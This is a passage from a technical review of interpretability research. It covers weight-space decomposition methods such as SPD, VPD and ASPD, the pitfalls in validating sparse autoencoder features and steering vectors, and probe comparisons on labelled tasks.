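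Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey had been unsure how the output matrix worked, so this last result isn't strictly the recovery of a known mechanism. The earlier method had split the matrix into about 100 pieces, but they prefer SPD's decomposition because it reproduces the network's computations more cleanly.

SPD also worked when the neurons were spread over two or three layers, although those results depended on the random seed. When the minimality loss was weighted too lightly, a single input feature activated many subcomponents in the input matrix. When it was weighted too heavily, SPD split the output matrix into roughly one piece per function, and importances that should have been 1 fell far below it. High reconstruction losses can partly reveal the second problem, but the true mechanisms of a language model are unknown, so they can't be used to choose the weight.

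### Searching for the most damaging masks

In the identity-matrix example, the worst masks keep Q at full strength and remove R. Random masks will soon come close to this combination when there are only two pieces, but with thousands they may almost never produce the most damaging one. Bushnaq and colleagues developed adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which adds a search for masks that change the output as much as possible. The search uses gradient ascent and can reduce a subcomponent's strength only as far as its importance allows. Training then adjusts the subcomponents and importances so that even these masks do little damage.

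VPD also penalises subcomponents that are important too often, because a rank-one matrix can combine two unrelated mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some decompositions, where a subcomponent took part in one computation when v_c · x was strongly positive and in another when it was strongly negative. If S is a subcomponent's total importance over a batch of text (with each value raised to the power p), the new penalty is proportional to

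S log₂(1 + S).

Splitting one subcomponent with S = 100 into two with S = 50 each lowers the total penalty from about 666 to about 567.

In VPD, each original weight matrix equals the sum of its subcomponents plus a remainder. Training keeps the remainder small, and VPD always treats it as unimportant, so the searches can remove any fraction of it.

### Results on a four-layer language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, 28 million of them outside the embeddings. They split its 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 remained in use after training. On average, 205 were important at each token.

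The table shows the model's loss when different subcomponents are kept. The right-hand column gives the share of the total computation in the original training run that the model had used when it reached the same loss.

| Subcomponents kept, without the remainder | Loss | Training computation recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, for comparison | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| All, with random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
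| Those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The corresponding figure for the GPT-4 SAE from the introduction was 10%. That SAE replaced only one layer, whereas VPD decomposed the whole network except the embeddings. But the comparison is rough because the two models differ so much in size.

The decomposition was much less robust to the most damaging masks. The KL divergence from the original model's output was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for these masks, 3.84 after 80 steps, and 40.2 after 320 steps. Masking some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents can therefore destroy the model's output.

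Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness but don't think it should be complete. A search can exploit many tiny interactions between mechanisms that hardly matter on normal inputs, so a perfectly robust decomposition might have to list all of them as important. They suggest requiring enough robustness for the removals researchers will perform, but acknowledge that nobody knows how much that is.

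When each method replaced all four MLPs, VPD increased the model's loss less than two kinds of transcoder did for a given number of active pieces. One kind imitates each MLP separately, and the other has features that can affect several layers. But VPD was trained on the model's final output, while the transcoders were trained to reproduce activations at each layer. When the training objectives matched, VPD no longer had a clear lead, although its performance depended less on which objective was used for evaluation.

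The researchers measured interpretability with an intruder test. A language model sees several texts on which a component is active and one on which it isn't, and has to pick out the odd one. Random guessing gives a score of 20%. VPD's subcomponents scored about as well as transcoders with the usual layer-by-layer training, but only after the researchers ignored importances below 0.1. This adjustment seems fair, since dropping the subcomponents below that threshold raised the model's loss only from 2.94 to 2.95.

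VPD had a clearer advantage on feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrower ones. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with between half and four times the original number of subcomponents, it always used between 6,500 and 7,000 (counted slightly differently from above). The number of features the transcoders used grew almost in proportion to the size of their dictionaries.

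VPD can find a stable number of subcomponents without finding the same ones each time. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) compares two decompositions of this model made with different random seeds. The average cosine similarity between best-matching subcomponents was 0.51 for the directions they read and 0.48 for the directions they write. Some of the disagreement may have harmless causes, such as the free choice of directions within a larger mechanism, but the match is still far from the near-perfect recovery in toy networks.

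### Predicting "her", and a manual edit

In one case study, Bushnaq and colleagues examined how the model predicts "her", with a probability of 0.586, after "The princess lost". They chose the prompt and the word, so this was supervised attribution using components found without labels. They kept as few subcomponents as possible while preserving the prediction. At first they tested only the removal of all the other subcomponents, and then they added random masks and the search for damaging masks.

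| Method of choosing the circuit | Subcomponents | Probability of "her" with only these kept | With damaging masks on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing everything else | 6 | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |
| Random and damaging masks | 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

The six subcomponents formed two pathways. One carried the information that "princess" is female to the next token, and the other detected the verb "lost" and made an object pronoun more likely. Both pathways were prominent in the larger circuit. Removing one subcomponent of the first pathway from the full model changed its top prediction to "his".

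The small circuit predicts "her" more confidently than the model does, but it is an incomplete explanation because it leaves out subcomponents that support other predictions and subcomponents that suppress them. Bushnaq and colleagues think many published circuits have the same problem, because researchers usually test a circuit by removing everything outside it at once. Arora and colleagues' neuron circuits, for example, passed a test that replaced all the other neurons with average values. A search for damaging masks may be too strict, however, since the combinations it finds might never arise in normal use, so some of the 150 subcomponents may not be important to how the model normally predicts "her".

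In another experiment, Bushnaq and colleagues manually edited a subcomponent that was important mainly on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They changed the direction it writes so that it strongly promoted the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

Bushnaq and colleagues compared this manual edit with LoRA fine-tuning. An adapter trained on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects than the manual edit. One trained on ten examples had fewer side effects on nearby text but more on text in general. The manual edit needed no training examples. The adapters also relied on VPD, because their training examples came from places where the subcomponent was important. They say they picked this task because the model had a few subcomponents devoted to emoticons, so the result doesn't show how well the method would edit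 a typical behaviour.

### Facts about two athletes

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) earlier used SPD to study factual recall in GPT-2 small. Christensen and Smith adapted SPD to transformers by letting the predicted importance of a subcomponent depend on other tokens in the text. They then decomposed the model using two sentences that it completed correctly, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf".

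They found 96 active subcomponents. In the MLP of the first layer, two were active only on the tokens "obe" and "Bryant", and one only on "Woods". To suppress a subcomponent, they removed its contribution from the original weight matrix:

W′ = W − (ûᵀ W v̂) û v̂ᵀ,

where û and v̂ are the directions it writes and reads, scaled to length one. Suppressing the "Woods" subcomponent made "golf" much less likely but had little effect on the basketball sentence. For Bryant, the largest effect came from suppressing both subcomponents, perhaps because "Kobe" alone is strongly associated with basketball. When asked for the most famous athlete in golf, the edited model still answered "Tiger Woods", so the edit affected only recall from athlete to sport.

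Christensen and Smith suggest that they may have found where the model stores these facts, and that some facts start in the first MLP. The evidence is weak because, as with ROME's edits, changing a fact in one layer doesn't show that the model stores it there. A subcomponent active on "Bryant" might also help the model recognise the player, in which case suppressing it should damage other facts about him. Asking the edited model where he was born, for example, would help distinguish the two explanations.

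Choosing the two sentences also meant choosing which facts to look for. SPD received no "basketball" or "golf" labels, but Christensen and Smith decomposed the model only on text expressing two facts they had chosen. The experiment shows that SPD can find weights involved in a chosen fact, but not that someone who decomposed the model on ordinary text would have noticed that fact.

Such a small dataset also creates a technical problem, because the activations from two sentences cover only a few directions, so a subcomponent can have almost any effect on other inputs without increasing the training losses. Vigouroux and Sharkey showed this with a 12-layer model and the prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which Python programmers normally complete with "np" and "pd". When they decomposed the model on these prompts alone, removing any of the resulting subcomponents badly disrupted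 the model's output on other text. Christensen and Smith had tried to limit such problems by masking only some layers at a time, so their subcomponents may have had fewer side effects.

Vigouroux and Sharkey solved this by training on ordinary text as well. The subcomponents have to reproduce the output by themselves on the chosen prompts, while on ordinary text the remainder of each matrix stays at full strength and handles everything else. Removing the subcomponents specific to "np" or "pd" then erased the completion and left other predictions almost unchanged. Swapping the directions written by two pairs of subcomponents made the model import numpy as "pd" and pandas as "np". The swap is stronger evidence than the erasure, because damage to the weights would be unlikely to produce exactly the other answer.

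The method can also handle broader targets, such as CSS, the language that controls the appearance of web pages. For CSS, it found 1,638 subcomponents in the four-layer model, using about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition. Vigouroux and Sharkey call the method unsupervised because the user supplies texts but no measure of behaviour. But the choice of texts is already part of a query, and the method won't find mechanisms that the model doesn't use on those texts.

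### Linking weights to activation features

In September 2026, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, introduced activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), which they applied to models as large as Qwen-3-8B. It learns an SAE-like dictionary and a set of rank-one weight components together. Each feature has its own component, which is switched on only when the feature is active. If g_c is 1 when feature c is active and 0 otherwise, the weight matrix's output is approximately

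ŷ = Σ_c g_c (v_c · x) u_c.

ASPD trains on two reconstruction errors, one for the activations and one for the output of the weight matrix. The second error provides a training signal directly at the matrix, whereas VPD relies on changes in the model's final output, which may be many layers away.

Cao and colleagues compared ASPD with VPD and with a transcoder, which they show to be a special case of the same formula. They ran an intruder test, where the chance score is 0.20, and tested edits to the weights. For each edit, they removed the components with the largest estimated effect on one feature of a separate SAE, then divided the change in that feature by the change in other features. The table shows this ratio divided by the ratio from removing the same number of random components, so 1 means no better than random.

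| Method | Intruder: GPT-2 small | Intruder: Gemma-2-2B | Intruder: Qwen-3-8B | Edit: GPT-2 small | Edit: Gemma-2-2B | Edit: Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| VPD with a local reconstruction loss | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.1 |

On Gemma, ASPD scored 0.62 in the intruder test and VPD scored 0.20, exactly at chance. But Cao and colleagues trained both methods themselves, and the table covers only one weight matrix from each model, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed all the matrices of their model together. Cao and colleagues also used the same main loss weights for VPD on all three models, although the best settings may differ. Ignoring small importances, as Bushnaq and colleagues did, didn't lift VPD much above chance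 on the two larger models. The comparison is therefore good evidence that VPD doesn't transfer easily to larger models, but not that a carefully tuned version would fail.

The transcoder matched ASPD on the intruder test for Qwen and did better at editing Gemma, so linking components to activation features doesn't always help. Adding the local training signal to VPD raised its score on Gemma only to 0.25, so that signal doesn't explain most of ASPD's lead.

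ASPD also drops two of the requirements that motivated SPD and VPD. Its components don't have to add up to the original weights, and it doesn't test whether inactive components can be removed in any combination. Cao and colleagues found that adding these requirements to the transcoder generally made its results worse. Without them, though, the training doesn't rule out a split like the one in the identity-matrix example, where each common input has its own piece.

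In a separate experiment, Cao and colleagues used ASPD to decompose all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 components. They looked for a known circuit that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They found components for several of its steps, including ones that detect repeated names. Removing one pair of components largely suppressed the attention pattern that helps the model avoid repeating "John".

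ASPD had no labels for this circuit, but Cao and colleagues knew from earlier work which attention heads to examine and what each was supposed to do. Even with that guidance, some components were broader than the mechanisms the researchers were looking for. One responded to any token that followed a name, but the circuit depends on which name came before.

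## Whether validation scores separate discoveries from artefacts

Cao and colleagues could compare their components with a circuit that others had already identified. Most discovered components have no such reference, so researchers score them instead. Besides reconstruction, automatic explanation, ablation and steering, they often use two tests. Sparse probing measures how accurately a classifier can identify a labelled concept, such as the sentiment of a review, from one or a few features. Causal editing measures whether changing feature values can alter one fact in the model's output without disturbing others.

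A high validation score is evidence of a discovery only if an artefact would score lower. Several groups have checked this by scoring components that should contain little worth discovering, and by repeating the training and scoring to see what changes.

### Scoring an explanation

Korznikov and colleagues give GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, up to 15 texts on which a feature is most active and ask for a short description of the feature. A separate copy of the model is given only the description and 100 new texts. Fifty of these activate the feature at various strengths, and the rest are random texts that don't. The copy predicts whether each text activates the feature, and the score is the share of correct predictions.

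Suppose the description is "requests for dangerous instructions" and the predictions come out like this:

| | Predicted active | Predicted inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Feature active (50 texts) | 44 hits | 6 misses |
| Feature inactive (50 texts) | 4 false alarms | 46 correct |

The score is (44 + 46)/100 = 0.90, where guessing would give 0.50.

A score of 0.90 sounds better than it is, because half of the test texts activate the feature, compared with perhaps one in 1,000 ordinary texts. Among 100,000 ordinary texts, 100 would activate the feature. At the same error rates, the description would match 88 of those and 7,992 others, so only about 1% of the matching texts would activate the feature.

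Random texts are also an easy test. If the feature were active only on requests about explosives, the description would be too broad, but 50 random texts are unlikely to include a request about poison that would show this.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares this kind of test, called detection, with two others. In fuzzing, a language model sees texts with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. In simulation, the language model predicts how strongly the feature activates on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real values. Simulation is more detailed but takes much more compute. None of the three tests involves the output of the model being studied.

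### SAEs with frozen parts

To find out how much these scores depend on what an SAE learns, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 features on activations from Gemma 2 2B and compared them with three restricted versions:

- With a frozen decoder, the dictionary directions keep random values. Training can change only when each feature is active.
- With a frozen encoder, random values determine when each feature is active. Training can change only the directions.
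- With a soft-frozen decoder, everything can change, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

They report that these baselines match fully trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). But the figures for probing and editing come from different baselines, as the full results for one SAE design show:

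| BatchTopK SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing (one feature) | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |

No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every test. Korznikov and colleagues also ran 30 comparisons for each measure, using two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, with three training runs per version. The trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of the 30 comparisons on probing, 20 on editing and all 30 on explained variance.

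In the editing test, researchers take a statement such as "Paris is in France" and replace some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The score averages two results: whether the chosen attribute changes, so that the model now puts Paris in Japan, and whether other attributes stay the same, so that the model still says people there speak French. An edit that did nothing would still score about 0.5, because it would fail the first check completely but pass the second. One Llama baseline scored 0.485 on editing even though it explained none of the variance and did no better than guessing on probing.

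The frozen decoder in the table scores only a quarter as far above 0.5 as the trained SAE does. In the other Gemma layer and in Llama, even the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so the test could show almost no difference between them and the baselines. The soft-frozen decoder is the only baseline that matches the trained SAE on a layer where the editing test clearly works.

That baseline can still learn a good deal. Any direction it is allowed to reach can be as far from its start as

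w = 0.8r + 0.6u,

where r is the random start and u is any perpendicular direction, both of unit length. With 2,304 dimensions, r is almost perpendicular to any particular direction the SAE might want to learn, so w can have a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with that direction. The closest of 73,728 purely random directions would typically manage only about 0.1.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a feature's true direction has practically no chance of lying within the allowed range of any random start. This rules out close recovery of the directions, but not partial recovery. The encoder is also unrestricted, so a feature can learn when to be active, and explanation and probing scores depend only on when it is active. When the researchers raised the required similarity with the random start to 0.95, which leaves a similarity of about 0.31 with a learned direction, the editing score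 fell from 0.728 to 0.681 and the probing score from 0.659 to 0.637.

The frozen encoder is therefore a better test of explanation scores, because its features can't learn when to be active. About 30% of them still scored above 0.7. This is well short of the headline figure of 0.87, but it makes a score of 0.7 for one feature weak evidence that training found anything. Random features also do better than guessing on sparse probing, which Korznikov and colleagues attribute to the size of the dictionary. Among tens of thousands of features, a few will match a concept by chance, and the test uses labels to choose the best one.

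### SAEs trained on random transformers

Heap and colleagues randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the weights with random numbers with the same mean and variance. They then trained ordinary SAEs on the activations and scored 100 features from each. In the larger models, the explanation scores for random and trained transformers were similar. As a control, they gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance.

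The control suggests why random transformers do so well. An untrained transformer that gives "bomb" the same starting vector every time will still produce activations from which an SAE can recognise the word. A feature active only on "bomb" is also very easy to describe. One commenter in a forum discussion of the result, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, noted that all three sampled features shown for the random models were of this kind.

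The discussion also cites a similar test that Anthropic ran in 2023 on a one-layer model with random weights. The researchers found many single-token features, but couldn't make sense of most of the others. A commenter gave the example of a feature in trained models that tracks a token's position in the text, and argued that no SAE would find it in a random transformer.

Heap and colleagues' own measurements support this explanation. They measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of the trained models, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract concepts, but stayed low in the random models. The average explanation score does not reflect this difference, because a correct description of a single-token feature counts as much as a correct description of an abstract one.

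They don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. A description such as "active on the word 'bomb'" can be accurate even for a random transformer, so its high score isn't evidence that the model learned a concept of danger.

### Training again with another seed

A feature that depends on an SAE's random starting weights is unlikely to be a basic unit of the language model. Paulo and Belrose tested for this dependence in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They found the 30% overlap for Llama 3 8B mentioned in the introduction, and a 42% overlap between two Pythia-160M SAEs with about 33,000 features each. Across nine SAEs, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the others. SAEs with larger dictionaries shared a smaller proportion of their features, while longer training and the older L1 penalty increased the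 proportion.

Features that appeared in only one run could still have descriptions that scored well. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865, compared with an average of 0.72 for all features. Its closest match in the other SAE was active on fragments inside longer words, but a researcher with only the first SAE would have had no reason to doubt the feature.

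Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, to see which kinds of feature reappear across runs. On average, a feature had a close match in about 75% of the other runs, but most features reappeared either nearly always or almost never. Word fragments appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features, compared with 11% for stable ones. Removing unstable features did much less damage to reconstruction and next-token prediction than removing stable ones, even when four times as many were removed to compensate for their being active less often.

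The unstable features may not be pure noise. Together, they occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, although each run divided it differently. The rotated dictionary discussed earlier is a simple example. Because d₁ and d₂ span the same plane as e₁ and e₂, two runs can find the same plane without finding any of the same directions in it.

Discarding all unstable features would be risky when searching for rare behaviours, because they were active on an average of 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable features. An average over ordinary text can also hide a feature with a large effect on a few unusual inputs.

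### Training with less data

Reproducing a dictionary takes more data than getting good scores. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, October 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with ones trained on 500 million tokens. At 5 million tokens, reconstruction and sparse probing results were already close to those at 500 million. Explanation scores were sometimes higher with less data.

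The table shows how well the features of two SAE designs for Gemma 2 2B matched those of the full-data version. For each feature, the researchers found the best match separately for the encoder and the decoder. "Same counterpart" means that the encoder and decoder matched the same feature, and a strict match also requires both cosine similarities to exceed 0.7.

| Training tokens | BatchTopK: same counterpart | BatchTopK: strict match | ReLU: strict match |
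|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 47.3% |

The looser criterion can pair features with little in common. In one pair, the small-data feature responded to medical words, especially those about cancer, and its counterpart responded to mathematical expressions and code.

Even the strict percentages may be too high as estimates of reproducibility. Two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list have the same index number in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from different random weights. Changing the starting weights as well as the data would probably reduce the agreement.

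The choice of data can also raise one score while lowering another. Training on activations chosen to be as different from one another as possible improved explanation scores in 79% of comparisons with random sampling, but usually made reconstruction worse.

Reproducibility needs its own baseline, because two large random dictionaries will contain some similar directions by chance. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* uses random dictionaries as that baseline. In some experiments with limited computation, reconstruction seemed to have stopped improving while the similarity between runs was still within 1.5% of the random level.

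### How noisy the benchmarks are

In May 2026, Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* examined SAEBench, the most widely used collection of tests for SAEs. In one part of the study, Chanin scored the same published SAE five times, changing only the random choices made during testing. The right-hand column gives the smallest difference between two single-run scores that would be unlikely to come from those random choices alone.

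| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic explanation | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one feature, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing, one feature, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Causal editing | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 features | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.083 |

Korznikov and colleagues found a gap of 0.029 on probing between fully trained and frozen-decoder SAEs. A gap of that size would be within the noise of a single comparison using five datasets, but they averaged three runs, which makes smaller differences detectable.

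The last two rows are ablation tests. For spurious correlation removal, researchers train a probe on deliberately biased text, for instance where every doctor is a man. They then remove the features most associated with gender and measure how much of the bias disappears. For targeted probe perturbation, they remove the features that matter most to a probe for one profession and check whether this damages that probe more than it damages probes for other professions.

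These two tests are noisy and, more seriously, can favour SAEs that have barely trained. When the tests removed 500 features, both scores fell as the SAEs trained for longer. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using the tests to evaluate SAEs.

The other tests also often fail to separate similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants that differed in one setting, with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 measures clearly separated the variants from chance. Four measured reconstruction, two were versions of probing with 113 datasets, and one was causal editing. On several other measures, the best variant differed for each seed.

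Even a repeatable score can measure the wrong thing. Causal editing is one of the least noisy tests in the table, but an edit that does nothing still scores about 0.5. Chanin could check probing and ablation scores against artificial data with known features, but could not do the same for explanation scores, which need real text, or for causal editing, which needs a real language model.

### Splitting and absorption

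Some misleading features result from the sparsity penalty working as designed. Paulo and Belrose describe two such problems from earlier research, feature splitting and absorption. Feature splitting also affected the transcoders in the comparison with VPD. In absorption, a broad feature stays in the dictionary but is inactive where a narrower feature has taken over its role. In their example, a feature for words starting with L is inactive on "lion" because "lion" has its own feature.

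To see why training can favour absorption, suppose the activation for "lion" is d_L + d_lion, where the two directions are perpendicular and have unit length. An SAE could describe it in two ways:

| Description of "lion" | Active features | Sum of coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Separate features for d_L and d_lion | 2 | 2 |
| One feature in the direction d_L + d_lion | 1 | 1.41 |

The single feature alone and a combination that includes the broad "starts with L" feature both reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the two sparsity penalties favour the single feature. That feature already includes the information that the word starts with L, so the broad feature can be inactive.

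Absorption can mislead someone who tests only the broad feature. Ablating it would have no effect on "lion", even if the model uses the word's first letter. The description "words starting with L" would also be wrong about "lion", but a test with 100 texts might contain no such words. Similarly, a general feature for harmful requests could be inactive on requests about bombs if a separate bomb feature had absorbed them, and a monitor that used only the general feature would miss those requests.

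Splitting makes each narrow feature look less important than the behaviour as a whole, because ablating one leaves the others in place. It also makes the number of features a poor guide to the number of concepts in the model. Ghosh and colleagues report that more training data doesn't reliably reduce absorption. Their absorption scores were often better with less than the full 500 million tokens.

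### Examples from a single dataset

A feature's top examples can also suggest the wrong description if they all come from one dataset. For example, a feature might be active whenever a writer apologises. In a collection of customer-service messages, most apologies might concern late deliveries, so someone reading the top examples could call it a late-delivery feature. That description would score highly on new messages from the same collection, but in conversations with an AI assistant, the feature might be active mainly on refusals that begin with "I'm sorry".

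The remedy is to test texts where the two explanations make different predictions, such as apologies unrelated to deliveries and delivery complaints that contain no apology. Drawing more messages from the original collection wouldn't help much.

In this example, the dictionary is right and only the feature's name is wrong. If apologies and late deliveries had always occurred together in the SAE's training data, the dictionary might contain a single feature for both. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also notes this limit of reconstruction. A second dataset could then show that the feature mixes the two, but it couldn't separate them.

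### What steering can and can't show

Steering changes what the model does, so it can show that a direction produces a behaviour, but not that the model normally uses that direction or that it is the only one that works.

Suppose an activation has two entries, and the strength of a behaviour depends only on their sum. Adding (1, 0) has the same effect as adding (0, 1), although the two vectors are perpendicular. If the second entry is always zero on ordinary text, the model normally controls the behaviour through the first entry alone. Steering along the second would work equally well, so nobody could tell from the outputs which entry the model normally uses.

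Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give the general argument. For a small push of strength α along a vector v, the model's logits change by approximately αJv, where J is the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the activation. If Jv₀ = 0 for some other vector v₀, then

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv,

so v and v + v₀ have the same effect. A real model has many more logits than activation entries, so there may be no direction with exactly zero effect, but a direction with a very small effect causes the same problem in practice.

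One study tested steering vectors on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B with five traits, including politeness and sentiment. Adding a random perpendicular vector to the steering vector changed the outputs by an average of 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations, below the study's 0.2 threshold for a negligible difference.

These results are informative only where the original vector had a clear effect, since two vectors that do nothing will also seem equivalent. That could explain why the effects of two sentiment vectors for Llama differed by only 0.19 standard deviations, even though the vectors pointed in largely opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.54).

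*I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors*, a post from the summer 2024 session of MATS, a research training programme, begins with a vector, found by unsupervised search, that made a small Qwen chat model answer in Python. The author then searched for more vectors that affected later activations similarly but were perpendicular to the original and to one another. Of the vectors found in this 2,048-dimensional space, more than 800 also made the model write code.

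This doesn't mean that the model has 800 representations of code. If g is the gradient of some measure of code-writing, and u₁, …, u_K are perpendicular vectors of unit length, then

(g · u₁)² + … + (g · u_K)² ≤ ‖g‖².

If 800 such vectors have equal effects, each has at most 1/√800, or about 1/28, the effect of the best direction. Making each one 28 times as long would compensate. Even a model with a single code direction could therefore have hundreds of perpendicular steering vectors if they were long enough. The new vectors were much longer than the original, and the ones the author shortened to the original length no longer produced code.

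This calculation assumes that the effects of steering are linear, and another of the author's tests shows that they aren't. If they were, the average of several code vectors would also produce code, but steering with the average of the first 20 produced an ordinary refusal. The author considers whether the long vectors push activations outside their normal range, but notes that they worked on different kinds of prompt. Either way, finding a vector that produces code is very weak evidence about how the model normally decides to write it.

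Failing to steer a behaviour is also weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it, because the model may represent it in a way that no single fixed vector can capture. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) finds that steering works less well when the pairs of examples used to compute a vector give different directions for it.

Controls can make steering results more convincing. Researchers can compare against random directions or, as *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* proposes, randomly chosen SAE features. Steering is also more convincing when it confirms a specific prediction, as when replacing Texas features with California ones produced "Sacramento".

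To show that a model normally uses a direction, researchers also need evidence from unsteered text. The direction should be active when the behaviour occurs, and removing it should weaken the behaviour. Rosser's steering test of the bulleted-list atom, for example, doesn't show that the model uses that direction when it writes a list without steering.

The table shows which error each check can rule out, and an important one that remains possible.

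| Check | Error it can rule out | Error that remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of new activations | The dictionary loses most of the information | Wrong directions add up to the right activations |
| Explanation score on new texts | The description doesn't predict when the feature is active | The description is too broad, or fits only one dataset |
| Texts that separate rival descriptions, from several datasets | The description names something that merely accompanies the real trigger | The model doesn't use the feature |
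| SAE with frozen parts | Random directions or activation patterns would score as well | The learned feature is a blend of several concepts |
| Transformer with random weights | The feature would appear without any training of the model | The model learned the feature but doesn't use it for this behaviour |
| New random seeds | The feature is an accident of one run | Every run makes the same mistake |
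| Dictionaries of several sizes | The feature is broad or narrow only because of the dictionary's size | Absorption occurs at every size tested |
| Repeated scoring and several training runs | A difference between two SAEs is noise | The test measures the wrong thing |
| Ablation, with random features for comparison | Removing any similar feature would have the same effect | Other parts of the model compensate, so an important feature looks irrelevant |
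| Steering, with random directions of the same length | Any push of that size would produce the behaviour | The model normally uses a different direction |

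## Comparisons on concepts named in advance

A component that passes all these checks may still be of little practical use. If an SAE has recovered the concepts a model uses, its features should help people recognise or control those concepts. Researchers have tested this by comparing SAE features with labelled methods on the same tasks, and the labelled methods have mostly done better. Every task starts from a concept someone has already named, which suits labelled methods. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are better suited to finding unknown concepts.

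### Probes on 113 classification tasks

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a newspaper printed a headline on its front page, whether an athlete plays basketball, or whether one sentence follows logically from another. They recorded Gemma 2 9B's layer 20 activations on the last token of each text and trained two kinds of probe on them.

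The baseline probes used the raw activations and included logistic regression, a nearest-neighbour method and small neural networks. For each task, the SAE probes used logistic regression on only the values of the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average activation differed most between the two classes.

It was reasonable to expect the SAE probes to do better when labels are scarce. A raw activation has thousands of entries, so many directions will separate 20 labelled examples by accident. If a few features represent the concept, a probe restricted to those features is less likely to overfit.

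Kantamneni and colleagues scored each probe by its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. To imitate a practical choice between methods, they picked the probe with the best AUC on validation data and then measured its AUC on separate test data. They did this once with only the baselines available and once with SAE probes added. With plenty of balanced data, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUC, so some of the SAE probes that scored best on the validation data were evidently not the best on new examples.

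They then made the tasks harder in four ways:

| Difficulty | What they varied | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average improvement |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average improvement |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No average improvement over logistic regression |
| Changed texts | Eight tasks with, for example, translated test texts | Often worse than logistic regression |

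The results for the first three difficulties also held for Llama 3.1 8B. Probing scores trended slightly upward across eight SAE designs released between 2023 and 2024, but the trend was not statistically significant.

Earlier work by Anthropic found a small advantage for SAE probes that used each feature's maximum over all the tokens in a text. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on a random sample of their tasks. The share of tasks on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the SAE probes now used every token while the baselines used only the last one. When they added a baseline that learns how much weight to give each token, the share fell to 8.7%.

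Weak baselines may not explain every positive result. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, points out that studies with conflicting results also differ in the features they select and the classifiers they train, so differences in how they combine tokens may not fully explain the conflict.

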